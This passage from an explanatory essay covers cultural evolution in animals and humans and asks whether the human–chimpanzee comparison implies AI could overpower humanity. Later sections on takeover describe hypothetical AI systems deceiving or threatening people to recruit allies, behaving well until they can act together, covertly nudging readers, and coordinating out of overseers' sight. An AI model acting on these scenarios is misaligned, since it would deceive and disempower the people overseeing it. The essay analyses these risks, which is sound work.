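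Fourteen of the other 64 chimpanzees learned to use the box, all after watching a skilled animal at least nine times. Learning was still difficult. One chimpanzee, Maggie, watched 289 successful attempts but never succeeded herself, while Dolly watched 19 and then succeeded 1,381 times.

Also in 2024, Alice Bridges and colleagues reported a similar result with bumblebees. Their box took two steps to open, and only the second released sugar. No bee solved it alone, and the researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily adding a reward for the first step. Yet a third of the untrained bees that watched these demonstrators learned both steps without getting the extra reward.

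These experiments show that some animals can learn skills from others that they do not invent themselves. They don't show that animals develop such skills in the wild, because in both cases people designed the technique and trained the first animal to use it. There may be natural examples. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* (2022) describes local methods of cracking nuts and extracting honey that chimpanzees may have built up by adding to simpler ones, though nobody saw this happen. Van Leeuwen and colleagues also mention homing pigeons, which found more efficient routes over several "generations" as new birds replaced experienced ones, apparently without copying know-how.

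Later in 2024, Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued that such cases show cumulative culture can't be what makes humans special, and proposed that human culture is instead uniquely open-ended. Animal traditions improve for a while and then stop, because there are only so many ways to fly home or crack a nut. People can keep adding to what they do, and can use one invention to make others of a different kind. Morgan and Feldman suggest that people can do this because they can hold long sequences of steps in mind, with smaller goals inside larger ones. If they are right, culture's power depends partly on the abilities of individual minds.

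### The cognitive niche

Pinker develops that idea more fully, arguing that humans occupy a *cognitive niche*, a way of life that depends on reasoning about causes and working together. Almost everything an animal eats comes from another living thing that has evolved defences, such as speed, armour or poison. Other predators overcome these defences by evolving too, which takes many generations. People can invent a trap or a way to remove poison within a lifetime, too quickly for their prey to evolve a new defence.

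Pinker argues that technical knowledge, cooperation among unrelated people and grammatical language evolved together because each made the other two more useful. Language matters because grammar lets people say things nobody has said before. If a speaker has about ten choices for each word of a 20-word sentence, there are about 10^20 possible sentences. A chimpanzee can show another how to open a box but can't explain what to do if the box is jammed.

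Pinker's main example is how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos, which live in long burrows. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects at its entrance. They burn material from old termite nests to fill it with smoke, watch where the smoke comes out to find the other entrances, and seal them. Then they put their ears to the ground and dig where they hear the animal. Once, after several holes had missed the animal, a hunter tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened for the noise. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo. Earlier generations had probably passed down the use of termite nests, but Pinker thinks hunters improvise some of their methods, and the vine looks like an example.

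Boyd and colleagues don't deny that people reason like this, but they disagree with Pinker about where most useful techniques come from. Pinker emphasises people who work out a solution and test it within their lifetime, while Boyd and colleagues emphasise small changes, lucky accidents and selective copying over many lifetimes.

One of their examples fits both accounts. When guns reached West Greenland, Inuit hunters could not use them from kayaks, because the boat veered off course while they aimed. In 1824, a respected hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which failed. He then attached a wooden plate to the stern, like the rudders on European ships, but that didn't work well either. Younger hunters copied him anyway, but made the plates so badly that they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. There the plates kept the kayaks steady, and over the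 next 50 years hunters improved them into the modern design. Reimer understood the problem and experimented deliberately, as Pinker would expect, but the solution came from poor copies of an idea he had borrowed from another culture.

Explorers' failures are also weaker evidence against Pinker than they may seem. Franklin's men and the Netsilik had the same human intelligence, so comparing them shows what local knowledge adds but not what intelligence adds. A chimpanzee with the same Netsilik teachers as Amundsen would not have learned to sew a parka or build a snow house, even after two winters.

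### How far the credit can be divided

An ideal experiment would change people's individual abilities and their culture separately. The Polar Inuit come close to a test of culture, since they lost and regained their tools while their abilities stayed much the same. In the twentieth century, psychologists attempted to vary ability while keeping culture similar by raising young chimpanzees in human homes. The chimpanzees picked up some human habits but almost no speech. Both comparisons show a large effect, so individual ability and culture are both necessary for what humans have achieved.

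That doesn't tell us how much of the achievement is due to each. If two factors multiply each other, the question may have no answer, just as nobody can say how much of a field's area is due to its length and how much to its width. Intelligence and social life also shaped each other as they evolved. Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues (2025) describe this as a feedback loop in *The coevolution of cognition and sociality*, and note that group living can reduce the need for cognition as well as increase it. For instance, an animal that can follow others to food has less need to remember where the food is.

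People usually learn through a combination of trial and error and help from others. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025), which covers the last 3.3 million years, argues that trial and error works best when a culture organises it, as in an apprenticeship.

*Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* (2026) reports that social learning takes hold only in populations whose members have an intermediate understanding of their surroundings. If they understand too little, nobody is reliable enough to be worth copying, and if they understand a great deal, copying is hardly needed. On this account, some species may lack culture because their members have too little to teach one another, even if they can learn from others.

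Henrich's formula illustrates how much such a threshold could matter, although he designed it for a different purpose. If people in a population of 800 become slightly better at copying the skill in the table with α/β = 8, so that α falls from 8 to 7, the change per generation goes from −0.74 to +0.26. After 100 generations, a population with α = 8 would have lost the skill, and one with α = 7 would have improved it by 26 units, 26 times the gain in any one person's copying. Almost all of the difference between the two populations would be cultural, but a small difference between individuals would have caused it.

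The human record is consistent with this, but also with a larger gap in individual reasoning or an earlier change in how people lived together. Timing could help decide between these possibilities, for example if archaeologists found that complex tools spread long before or long after the changes in anatomy or group life that supposedly caused them. But thinking and talking leave few traces, and culture is only one of several proposed explanations for human evolution. *Through Time and Across Traits*, a 2026 paper on how to evaluate such explanations, also discusses the spread of grassland, endurance running, social manipulation within groups and the declining size of prey.

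## What brain size and the comparison with apes can show about AI

Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains. Humans live all over the planet, while chimpanzees live in a shrinking part of Africa and depend on people to leave them enough forest. Some writers conclude that a modest step beyond the human brain could give AI a similar advantage over humanity. Their argument has four steps:

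1. Human and chimpanzee brains are much alike, except that human brains are about three times as large.
2. This difference gave humans overwhelming power over chimpanzees.
3. AI developers can make their systems far more than three times as large.
4. So AI could gain overwhelming power over humans.

The analogy is attractive because it seems to apply to humanity as a whole as well as to individual people. A million chimpanzees could not design a bridge, so if AI were as far beyond humans as humans are beyond chimpanzees, humanity could not make up the difference with numbers. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that no number of chimpanzees can match a human's intellectual output. He also guessed, with what he admitted was "considerable handwaving", that researchers with brains four times as large would achieve significantly more than four times as many researchers with ordinary brains would.

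### Why size might be enough

Few animals have larger brains, which is puzzling if they are so powerful. Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a large brain is useful only after a long period of learning, and most animals die too young. Suppose a small mammal has a 50% chance of dying in any three months. Its chance of surviving 30 months is 0.5^10, or about one in 1,000, so a brain that took that long to train would almost never be worth having.

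The economist Arthur Robson made a related argument about humans. It makes sense for parents to raise slow-growing, large-brained children only if the children are likely to live long enough to justify the effort. Econlib (2005) compares this to a firm that gives out free samples only if it expects to stay in business long enough to earn back the cost. Robson notes that human death rates seem to have fallen as brains grew.

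Large brains also need a lot of energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's supply, which could otherwise help someone survive a famine or an infection. Shulman thinks the benefits and drawbacks of extra intelligence were closely balanced even in humans.

AI developers don't face these constraints. They don't have to protect a model from predators while it trains, and doubling its computing power only about doubles the cost. On this account, larger brains would have made many animals more intelligent, but only humans lived in a way that could support such brains, and AI developers can now scale up much further.

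Yudkowsky also expects large gains from better minds, but he doesn't think brain size explains most of the increase in intelligence during human evolution. *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's. If making that brain four times larger had been enough to produce a human, he argues, evolution would have taken a much shorter path. In *New report*, an outline of his 2013 paper, he attributes most of the increase to improved "software", meaning the way the brain processes information. Brains then grew because better software made additional brain tissue more useful.

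He adds that human evolution shows no sign of diminishing returns, since each improvement does not seem to have taken ten times as long as the one before. He accepts that this is hard to quantify. A fossil skull shows how large a brain was, but not how well its owner could think.

If brain size was enough to make humans more intelligent than apes, developers can make AI more intelligent by buying more chips. If software mattered more, they also have to discover better algorithms, and nobody can tell from the fossil record how hard that will be.

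### The biology of large brains

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counted the neurons in many species' brains and found that the human brain is roughly what one would expect of a primate brain of its size. Humans have about 86 billion neurons and chimpanzees about 28 billion. This supports the first step of the argument, because humans seem to have a larger version of the brain other primates have, not a fundamentally different kind.

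Her work also shows why brain weight is a poor way to compare different kinds of animal. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 40 times as heavy, but a primate brain with ten times as many is only about 13 times as heavy. The capuchin monkey has a 52-gram brain and the capybara, a giant rodent, has a 76-gram one, but the monkey has more than three times as many neurons in its cortex, the outer part of the brain that handles much of perception and thought.

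Counting neurons doesn't entirely solve the problem. African elephants have about 250 billion, three times as many as humans, but about 97% of them are in the cerebellum, a region that helps coordinate movement. That leaves fewer than ten billion for the rest of the brain, while the human cortex alone has about 16 billion. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, signals also take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. Honeybees find their way through mazes and landscapes about as well as mammals do, with brains that weigh about a milligram.

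The long-finned pilot whale appears to have more than twice as many neurons in its cortex as a human, but it has no technology. This is harder to explain if a large brain is enough to make a species powerful. Shulman points out that whales have no hands, so intelligence is less useful to them. This is plausible, but it means that a large brain makes an animal powerful only if the animal can act on what it works out.

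Brain size did not decide whether Neanderthals or modern humans survived. Neanderthals had hands, and their brains were as large as ours. They used fire and made sophisticated stone tools, but they died out about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into their territory. Their brains were a different shape and may have worked differently. They also seem to have lived in small, scattered groups, which would have made difficult skills harder to maintain if Henrich's model is right.

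Among people today, brain size is only weakly related to test scores. Shulman gives a correlation of 0.25 to 0.3, which means that brain size accounts for about 6% to 9% of the variation in scores. He uses this to estimate the effect of doubling the brain. Brain sizes have a standard deviation of about 10%, and he counts a doubling as roughly eight standard deviations:

8 × 0.25 = 2 standard deviations of ability, or about 30 IQ points

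The same method greatly underestimates the gap between humans and chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's brain is about 67% smaller than a human's, or 6.7 standard deviations. Multiplying by the correlation of 0.25 gives a difference in ability of about 1.7 standard deviations, or 25 IQ points. But people who score 25 points below average can talk, hold jobs and raise children, while no chimpanzee has learned to speak. Either size matters much more over large differences than over small ones, or most of the gap has other causes. So we can't use the correlation to predict what a mind several times larger than a human's could do.

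Humanity also gained most of its power long after brains reached their modern size. People have had brains of roughly today's size for about 300,000 years, but they began farming only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. For about 96% of that time, everyone lived by foraging. Foragers spread across most of the planet, but they had no cities, armies or engines. These may have required larger brains, but they also required discoveries accumulated over hundreds of thousands of years. AI would not need that long, because developers train it on what people have already discovered.

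### Steps that happen only once

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding argues that humans cannot fall behind AI in the way that chimpanzees fell behind humans. He accepts that humans do better than chimpanzees on a wide range of mental tasks, although chimpanzees have beaten people in some tests of working memory and some video games. But he thinks the large difference in power comes from two changes that can happen only once.

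One difference between people and chimpanzees is symbolic language, which lets people think and talk about abstract ideas. Chimpanzees have no physics, whereas people can predict the movements of the planets very accurately. An AI could make these predictions slightly better, but it could not repeat the change from having no physics to having some. The other difference is cumulative technology. Chimpanzees get their energy from what they eat, while humanity uses hundreds of quintillions of joules a year from other sources. Vinding expects AI to increase figures like this, as people already do every year, but does not expect it to make another change of the same kind.

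He also rejects the idea that future AI will be as incomprehensible to people as people are to animals. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. People can think abstractly, so they can understand a good deal about minds more capable than their own. Similarly, Naam points out that people can already use physics to calculate how much computing a computer large enough to surround a star could do.

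But understanding an opponent's limits does not always help in a contest. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can say which moves a chess program might make, and will still lose to it. A difference in degree can also be decisive. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, both sides had language and cumulative technology, but a British-led army with machine guns and modern artillery killed about 12,000 of its opponents and lost about 50 of its own soldiers.

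The soldiers' brains had nothing to do with that result, so the battle supports Vinding's account of where human power comes from. It does not support the hope that humanity is safe because it has already taken the two great steps. Vinding's main conclusion is only that the analogy makes people too ready to expect one AI to leap ahead of everyone through an improvement in its own design. He says explicitly that he is not recommending complacency about AI.

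### What natural selection favoured

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, has a different objection. He argues that chimpanzees are bad at technology because natural selection hardly favoured skill at it. Designing tools and building on others' knowledge matter little in a chimpanzee's life, so fairly simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at both.

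Christiano thinks human evolution is a poor guide to how quickly AI will improve. He thinks evolution was like a runner's first swimming lessons, when she may improve very quickly, while AI development is more like a swimming career. Developers always want their systems to be useful, so they should find the simple improvements early and make steady progress after that. People would then have many slightly weaker systems before anyone built one that could overpower humanity.

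In an online discussion, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about what follows from this. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech" but not 10% of humanity's effect on the world. For example, they haven't travelled 10% of the way to the Moon, and they can't drive cars even with ten times as many accidents as humans. Human brains evolved for tasks such as making flint handaxes and outwitting other people, but turned out to be general enough to build nuclear power plants. He concluded that a small change in design can sometimes produce a large increase in general ability, regardless of what natural selection was favouring. He also objected that AI's different circumstances aren't in themselves a reason to expect smooth progress.

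This is a good reply to anyone who thinks such jumps are impossible. But building a nuclear plant also took centuries of shared discoveries, so the example doesn't show how much of the jump came from the change in design. It also doesn't show whether AI developers will find a similar change or have already found one.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo examines Christiano's argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He gives a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. He then considers three possible explanations for why other animals have so little culture, and estimates how likely each is to be the most important:

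- Culture is not very useful to animals without roughly human levels of other mental skills (40%).
- It would be useful, but natural selection does not directly favour it (45%).
- It is too complicated for such animals to evolve (15%).

Christiano's argument fits best with the idea that natural selection failed to favor something useful. Language, for example, is no use to the first animal that has it, because there is nobody to talk to. But Ngo notes that other kinds of cooperation have evolved despite similar obstacles, often by starting among relatives.

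If culture becomes useful only above a certain level of ability, AI progress might also be sudden. Ngo's example is the accuracy of copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the expected number of attempts up to the first failure is

1 / (1 − p)

This is ten attempts at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95%, and 100 at 99%. Small improvements in individual ability can therefore make a skill last much longer, especially when accuracy is already high. But some skills are easier to copy than others, so a population might cross this threshold for one skill at a time and see no sudden change overall.

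Ngo also gives only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue all simple but powerful changes to AI, as Christiano expects them to. Researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI, for years after an influential book criticised an early form of them in 1969, and they still don't fully understand what happens inside the networks they train. Developers may also train systems on whatever is easiest to measure instead of on what they want, and so miss useful abilities much as natural selection did. Ngo calls Christiano's argument plausible but "far from fully convincing".

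Experience so far fits Christiano's view better than the comparison with chimpanzees. AI systems have become useful for programming and forecasting while they still do badly at other parts of most jobs. Ngo suggests in a footnote that this is because people can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, whereas a wild animal has to do everything it needs to survive. But a jump could still come later, for instance when AI systems no longer need people to fill the gaps.

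### A backlog of learning

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope offers a more specific explanation of why human progress was so sudden. He is responding to people who expect a "sharp left turn", in which AI's abilities increase abruptly, as human abilities did, and outpace safety methods.

Pope compares learning within a lifetime with genetic evolution. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only small genetic changes carry over to the next generation. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each brain makes about 1.2 billion adjustments for every step of genetic evolution. Culture lets people pass on some of what they learn. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

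On this account, animals had been learning a great deal and losing it for millions of years, and humans found a way to keep some of it without their brains suddenly becoming much better. Pope argues that AI training has no comparable waste, because developers put most of their computing power into training one large model instead of training millions of models, deleting them and then making one small change to the design. He still thinks AI could improve very quickly if it did AI research or collected its own training data, but he sees these as different processes that can't be predicted from the human example.

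Jan Kulveit, who also researches AI safety, doubts this history. Animals already had ways to pass on more than their genes. Many learn by imitating their parents, and beavers leave dams for their young. About 10% of the neurons in some areas of a monkey's brain respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees another animal do the same, which may help it imitate. Kulveit asks why animals did not pass on more knowledge if doing so was so valuable and they already had the means.

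Pope answers that these methods gave each generation roughly the same advantage. A young beaver may inherit a dam, but beaver dams don't get better every century. Human culture was different because each generation could add to what it received. The experiments with chimpanzees and children support this distinction, but they can't show what first allowed human ancestors to start adding to what they received.

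Kulveit argues more broadly that nobody knows what did. People may have become better at passing on knowledge, or happened upon one idea that made further ideas possible. Comparing modern humans with modern chimpanzees may not help, because human genes have since had thousands of generations to adapt to culture. Similarly, chihuahuas are friendlier than wolves, but this doesn't mean their wolf ancestors had hidden friendliness that breeders suddenly released. He argues that since the cause is unknown, neither side can use it to predict whether AI will improve suddenly or gradually.

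Today's AI systems may also have more of a backlog than Pope allows. Kulveit notes that a language model can work out something new in one conversation and have no access to it in the next. If developers found a way to merge what millions of copies work out every day, progress might speed up for a reason similar to the one Pope gives for humans. The gain would probably be smaller than it was for humans, because developers can already save conversations and train new models on them.

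### Limits that AI does not share

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, questions whether AI needs to develop the way humans did. He was responding to a mathematical model by Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and others, in which large brains and learning from others evolve together. In the model, this happens only if animals copy each other accurately, some of them work things out for themselves, and extra knowledge is useful in their environment. The more successful animals also must not have far more offspring than the rest, or natural selection would favour individual problem-solving too strongly.

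Shah points out that the animals in this model need to learn from one another because brains require a lot of resources and lives are short. A brain twice as large requires more than twice the resources. For example, suppose that the resources a brain requires equal the square of the amount it learns. A single brain that works out 100 pieces of knowledge would require 100², or 10,000, units of resources. If 100 brains each worked out one piece and spent two more units of learning on what the others knew, together they would require 100 × 3², or 900, units of resources.

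Now suppose that the resources an AI needs are proportional to the amount it learns. One large AI that works out all 100 pieces needs 100 units, while a hundred smaller ones that each work out one piece and use two extra units for sharing need 300 in total. The large AI also doesn't die and take its knowledge with it. Culture may therefore have been the only practical route to great power for humans, but it may not be the only one for AI.

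This is an important reply to people who infer from human history that no single mind can become very powerful. But Shah's assumption about costs may be too favourable to large models. A larger model also needs more training data to make good use of its size, so doubling its size can roughly quadruple the training cost. A single AI that learned everything for itself would also have to repeat a great deal of human work. Shah expects that in practice AI will learn from people, because it can then use what they already know.

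### The village idiot and Einstein

The comparison with chimpanzees often comes with another picture, which places all minds on one scale, with the least intelligent person almost next to Albert Einstein. Vinding describes a version with rats at 30, chimpanzees at 60, the "village idiot" at 90, the average person at 98 and Einstein at 100. On this scale, AI might go from below the village idiot to above Einstein in a very short time and continue to several hundred.

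The width of the human range matters because people would have longer to prepare if AI took years to get from outperforming a typical person to outperforming the best one.

Vinding, like Grace, tests the scale with chess ratings. Beginners are rated about 300, novices about 800 and experts 2,000 to 2,199. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, and Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would be rated about 3,600. On these figures, the best human is about 2,600 points above a beginner but only about 700 below perfection, which is the opposite of what the scale suggests. Computing power grew about a millionfold during the four decades that chess programs took to cross the human range.

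The upper limit is uncertain, since the best programs now have ratings of around 3,600 on lists that rank only computers, and these ratings are hard to compare with human ones. A small gap at the top can also be decisive. Under the rating system, a player who is d points weaker than an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. For a gap of 700 points, this is about 0.017, so the best human would score fewer than two points in 100 games against a perfect player.

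AI has crossed the human range much faster in some other fields. In forecasting, the best systems went from about the level of the general public in 2024 to that of superforecasters in 2026. The width of the range probably depends on the task and on how much effort developers put into it.

The narrow scale does not follow from the fact that all human brains have nearly the same design, though people sometimes defend it that way. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) explains why by imagining a yard full of rocket cars that look alike. Some can go hundreds of miles an hour, while others barely move. The slowest car may just have a broken fuel tank. A mechanic could fix it in an afternoon because it already contains almost all of the design work, but someone building a car from scratch might need two centuries. A builder whose car matches the slowest one may therefore still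 be far from matching the fastest.

Grace suggests that people may differ for a similar reason. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation in intelligence, the most capable people have the same design as everyone else, with fewer faults. The range of human ability would then depend on how quickly mutations appear and how strongly natural selection removes them. It would not show how hard it is for engineers to build a more intelligent machine.

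Grace's argument removes a reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, but it gives no reason to expect a slow crossing. One of her readers asked whether computers might quickly become better versions of a single design. Grace replied that it would be strange for developers to have an excellent design but only broken examples of it. Since then, developers have often made language models more capable by training similar designs with more data and computing power. A small model is therefore a little like a broken example of an excellent design, although improving it can require a new data centre.

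### What the comparison still supports

Human evolution shows that a species with an ordinary primate brain plan can become far more powerful than all its relatives, and do so quickly by evolutionary standards. Nobody planned this, and no other ape could prevent it. AI's resemblance to earlier, harmless systems therefore doesn't guarantee that it will stay under human control. The analogy makes losing control of AI plausible, but we can't use it to estimate how likely that is.

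The comparison with apes also doesn't show how much capability a given increase in size adds. Humans have three times as many neurons as apes, but they also have language, longer lives and a culture that grew for hundreds of thousands of years, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences. An AI three times as large as another could be slightly better at most tasks or able to do something entirely new. Developers can learn more about this by testing models of different sizes than by comparing human and ape brains.

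The comparison with apes is weakest on shared knowledge, where the inference from individual to collective capability most needs support. Chimpanzees have almost no shared store of knowledge, so a human who can draw on humanity's can outdo any number of them. But humanity already has this store, and AI starts with a copy of much of it. To outperform humanity by as much as humans outperform chimpanzees, AI would have to use that knowledge much better than large human organisations do, or add to it much faster, even as people use their own AI tools to keep up.

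## Whether greater capability would be enough to take power

An AI that exceeded humanity's collective capability might still not gain power, because power depends on more than ability. An AI might also be able to take power without exceeding that capability, because people might not resist it together.

### How much resistance an AI would face

Suppose all of humanity's power comes to 100 units. If everyone resists, an AI needs more than 100 units to win. But if people with 30 units help the AI and people with another 30 stay out of the conflict, only 40 units resist it. The AI's side wins if

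AI's own power + helpers' power > resisters' power

so the AI needs just over 10 units of its own. Real power doesn't add up this neatly, but the example shows why an AI might not have to outdo humanity as a whole.

Karnofsky suggests in his Cold Takes post that AI systems could recruit human allies through deception, threats or genuine promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. The allies could then rent servers and buy property in their own names, and the authorities would find it hard to tell who was really using them.

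### The conquistadors as a precedent

In 1532, Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers. He arranged to meet Atahuallpa, who had just won a civil war against his brother, and took him hostage in an ambush. For months Pizarro gave orders through his prisoner. The Spaniards then killed Atahuallpa and ruled through other Incas, and by 1572 they controlled the region.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) compares this with two other conquests of the time. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and brought down the Aztec empire in a little over two years. Between 1506 and 1513, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. None of the three commanders had overwhelmingly better weapons. Cortés and Pizarro also had to fight other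 Spaniards during their conquests.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region with only slightly better technology and strategy. He therefore finds it less implausible that a small AI could take over the world. This could happen without the AI fighting people directly. One human faction might defeat another with the help of AI advisers, and those advisers might be the real rulers by the end of the conflict.

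In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo argues that a conqueror need not be stronger than everyone else combined. He describes conquest as persuading people to obey, with each victory bringing allies for the next battle. For example, suppose a conqueror with 12 units of strength faces ten rivals with 10 units each, and gains half of each defeated rival's strength. Ignoring losses in battle, the conqueror has 42 units after six victories, while the remaining four rivals have 40. The rivals can then no longer win by uniting, although they could have done so after the fifth defeat.

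Historians dispute how much the Spaniards achieved alone. Restall (2023), in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, argues that their African and native allies vastly outnumbered them, and that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and at least 80,000 native warriors in the final assault on the Aztec capital, so Spaniards made up little more than 1% of his army.

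Pizarro's ambush was also less decisive than in the popular story. Covey (2019), in *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca*, explains that Atahuallpa came with an unarmed bodyguard to what he thought was a diplomatic meeting. The Spaniards knew they had captured a rebel warlord, not conquered an empire. Pizarro was already forming alliances with other Incas who wanted the throne.

A second objection is that disease was the main cause of these conquests. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro, killed their emperor and led to the civil war. A critic of Kokotajlo's essay added that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa, where people had more immunity to European diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo replied that even if disease had made the Incas 90% weaker, the Spaniards would still have beaten an opponent 1,000 times their size, rather than 10,000 times. But a society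 that loses most of its people and leaders may lose far more than 90% of its strength, because the survivors can no longer organise a defence. Kokotajlo at first limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. Afonso succeeded without plague or civil war, though he captured ports rather than whole empires.

Famous conquests are also a biased sample, since few people remember failed expeditions. Kokotajlo answers that three such successes in one period, by people from one small part of Europe, are unlikely to be a coincidence. The Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so he didn't choose them from a long list of failures. When someone asked him after his talk about failed conquistadors, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. He did not know how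 many attempts had failed elsewhere.

The Spanish conquests are good evidence that a conqueror doesn't have to be stronger than everyone combined. They are much weaker evidence that a small advantage in ability is enough, because the Spaniards also depended on disease and on wars they had not started. The experience of the Spaniards' native allies is also a warning, because they used the Spaniards against their enemies, and the Spaniards later broke their treaties with them and ruled them too.

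### Why coups succeed or fail

In the discussion of Jenner and Treutlein's reply to Grace, the commenter who compared AI systems to ever better-armed soldiers gave another reason why no soldier has conquered the world. A single soldier cannot seize even a small city. The closest a soldier comes is a military coup, whose leaders have to persuade a large part of the army to join them. Many coups fail because the plotters can't coordinate. The plotters also have little reason to trust one another, since each is breaking a promise to the state.

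For *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and conducted 300 hours of interviews with participants. He found that coups tended to succeed when the plotters could make their victory look inevitable. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that Singh sees a coup as more like a *coordination game*, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing, than a battle or an election. Suppose each of ten officers will join a coup only if they expect at least five others to join. Then all ten will join if they expect the others to, and none will if they expect the others to stay out. The plotters can win by changing these expectations, without gaining any weapons.

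Poor coordination is therefore not reliable protection. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, there were about a dozen coup attempts a year in the 1970s, and roughly half succeeded. Since 2010 there have been only four or five attempts a year.

Coordinating might be easier or harder for AI systems than for officers. Copies of a model might trust one another more because they have the same weights, but they would have to plan without people noticing. Training AI systems to cooperate well could also make it easier for them to cooperate against people.

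Someone might also start a coup with an AI's help and then lose control of the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, an essay about small groups using AI to seize power, points out that such a person would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to restrain it. An AI with its own goals could then keep the power it was supposed to hand over.

Coup leaders need soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces. If governments replaced most of those people with AI systems and autonomous weapons, whoever controlled the machines would have far fewer people to persuade.

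### Intelligence and power among people

Grace doubts that greater intelligence usually wins against other advantages, such as money, allies and social standing. Elephants, for example, are much more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them. She cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. Elected representatives seem to be only slightly more intelligent than average, and Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, does not have major influence in the world.

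Grace distinguishes two predictions. The first is that someone who has more power than another person may use it to get even more. The argument for AI takeover depends on a stronger prediction, that the more intelligent of two people will gain on the other even if the other starts with more power. Grace knows of no good reason to believe the second prediction.

Grace's evidence is limited because income is a poor measure of power and most people with high IQs aren't trying to take power. Averages can also obscure the people who matter most. One of her readers suggests that the very highest earners, who hold a disproportionate share of wealth, probably have IQs above 130. Small differences in intelligence between people also may not show what a much larger difference would do, as Yudkowsky argued about human geniuses.

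Whether AI systems could take power also depends on how much of their thinking they devote to it. If they could do the work of 300 million people, as in Karnofsky's estimate, but spent only 1% of their effort on their own goals and a tenth of that on gaining power, they would be putting the work of 300,000 people into gaining power. That is three times the workforce of the Manhattan Project, though the AI systems would have to hide what they were doing. Grace thinks that AI's share of the world's thinking may grow slowly enough for people to gain experience in dealing with attempts to seize power.

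### What people allow AI systems to do

*Affordances* are the rights, money, access and standing that let an agent turn ability into results. Grace points out that a person's power depends greatly on whether they have a job, get paid, are a citizen or are the president. People might not give AI systems these affordances. If the money an AI earns goes to its owner, its success makes the owner more powerful. In that case, the AI gains only if it can use its work to pursue its own goals, for instance by writing advertisements that sell the product but also nudge readers slightly toward what the AI prefers.

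But people already give AI some power to act. Automated systems trade shares, recommend products and manage deliveries, and the engineer who rewrote Bun let AI agents change a widely used program. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push people to give AI much more. A company that checks every decision its AI makes could lose business to one that lets its AI act alone. Governments face similar pressure if they fear that rival countries will use AI to gain a military or economic advantage. Companies and governments might all prefer to keep people in charge but be unwilling to do so unless their rivals do too.

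Distrust works in the opposite direction. Grace argues that employers have a reason to avoid AI systems whose goals they can't check, even if those systems do good work. Suppose a person does work worth $100, and an AI's work on the same job is worth $120 but carries a 5% chance of causing $500 of damage. The AI is worth $95 on average, so the employer should choose the person. If the chance of damage falls to 2%, the AI is worth $110 on average, and the employer should choose it instead.

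Employers would normally estimate that chance from the AI's record. But Karnofsky describes AI systems that mostly behave well while they wait for an opportunity to act together, and their good behaviour makes people willing to give them more responsibility. A good record would not distinguish these systems from trustworthy ones. Employers might also ignore damage that would fall on other people. Withholding affordances is therefore a defence, but people may gradually give it up.

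### When AI tools help people keep control

People would have their own AI tools in any struggle with AI, so the level an AI has to beat rises as those tools improve. Grace argues that a smaller gap between people with tools and AI agents that act on their own would make any loss of control slower and easier to prevent, for example by subsidising work that people do. She doesn't claim that people with tools would always match such agents, and she expects agents to keep a large advantage in situations that change quickly, which could include an attempt to seize power.

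This defence depends on whether the AI tools keep working for people. Suppose people have 100 units of power, their tools add 60, and hostile AI systems have 50. The table shows what happens if the tools keep working for people, stop working, or start working for the hostile systems.

| What the tools do | People's side | Hostile side |
|---|---|---|
| Stay loyal | 160 | 50 |
| Stop working | 100 | 50 |
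| Change sides | 100 | 110 |

People are behind only in the last case. Doubling the tools' power would widen people's lead to 220 to 50 if the tools stayed loyal, but would put people further behind, at 100 to 170, if the tools changed sides. Better tools therefore protect people only if people can trust those tools.

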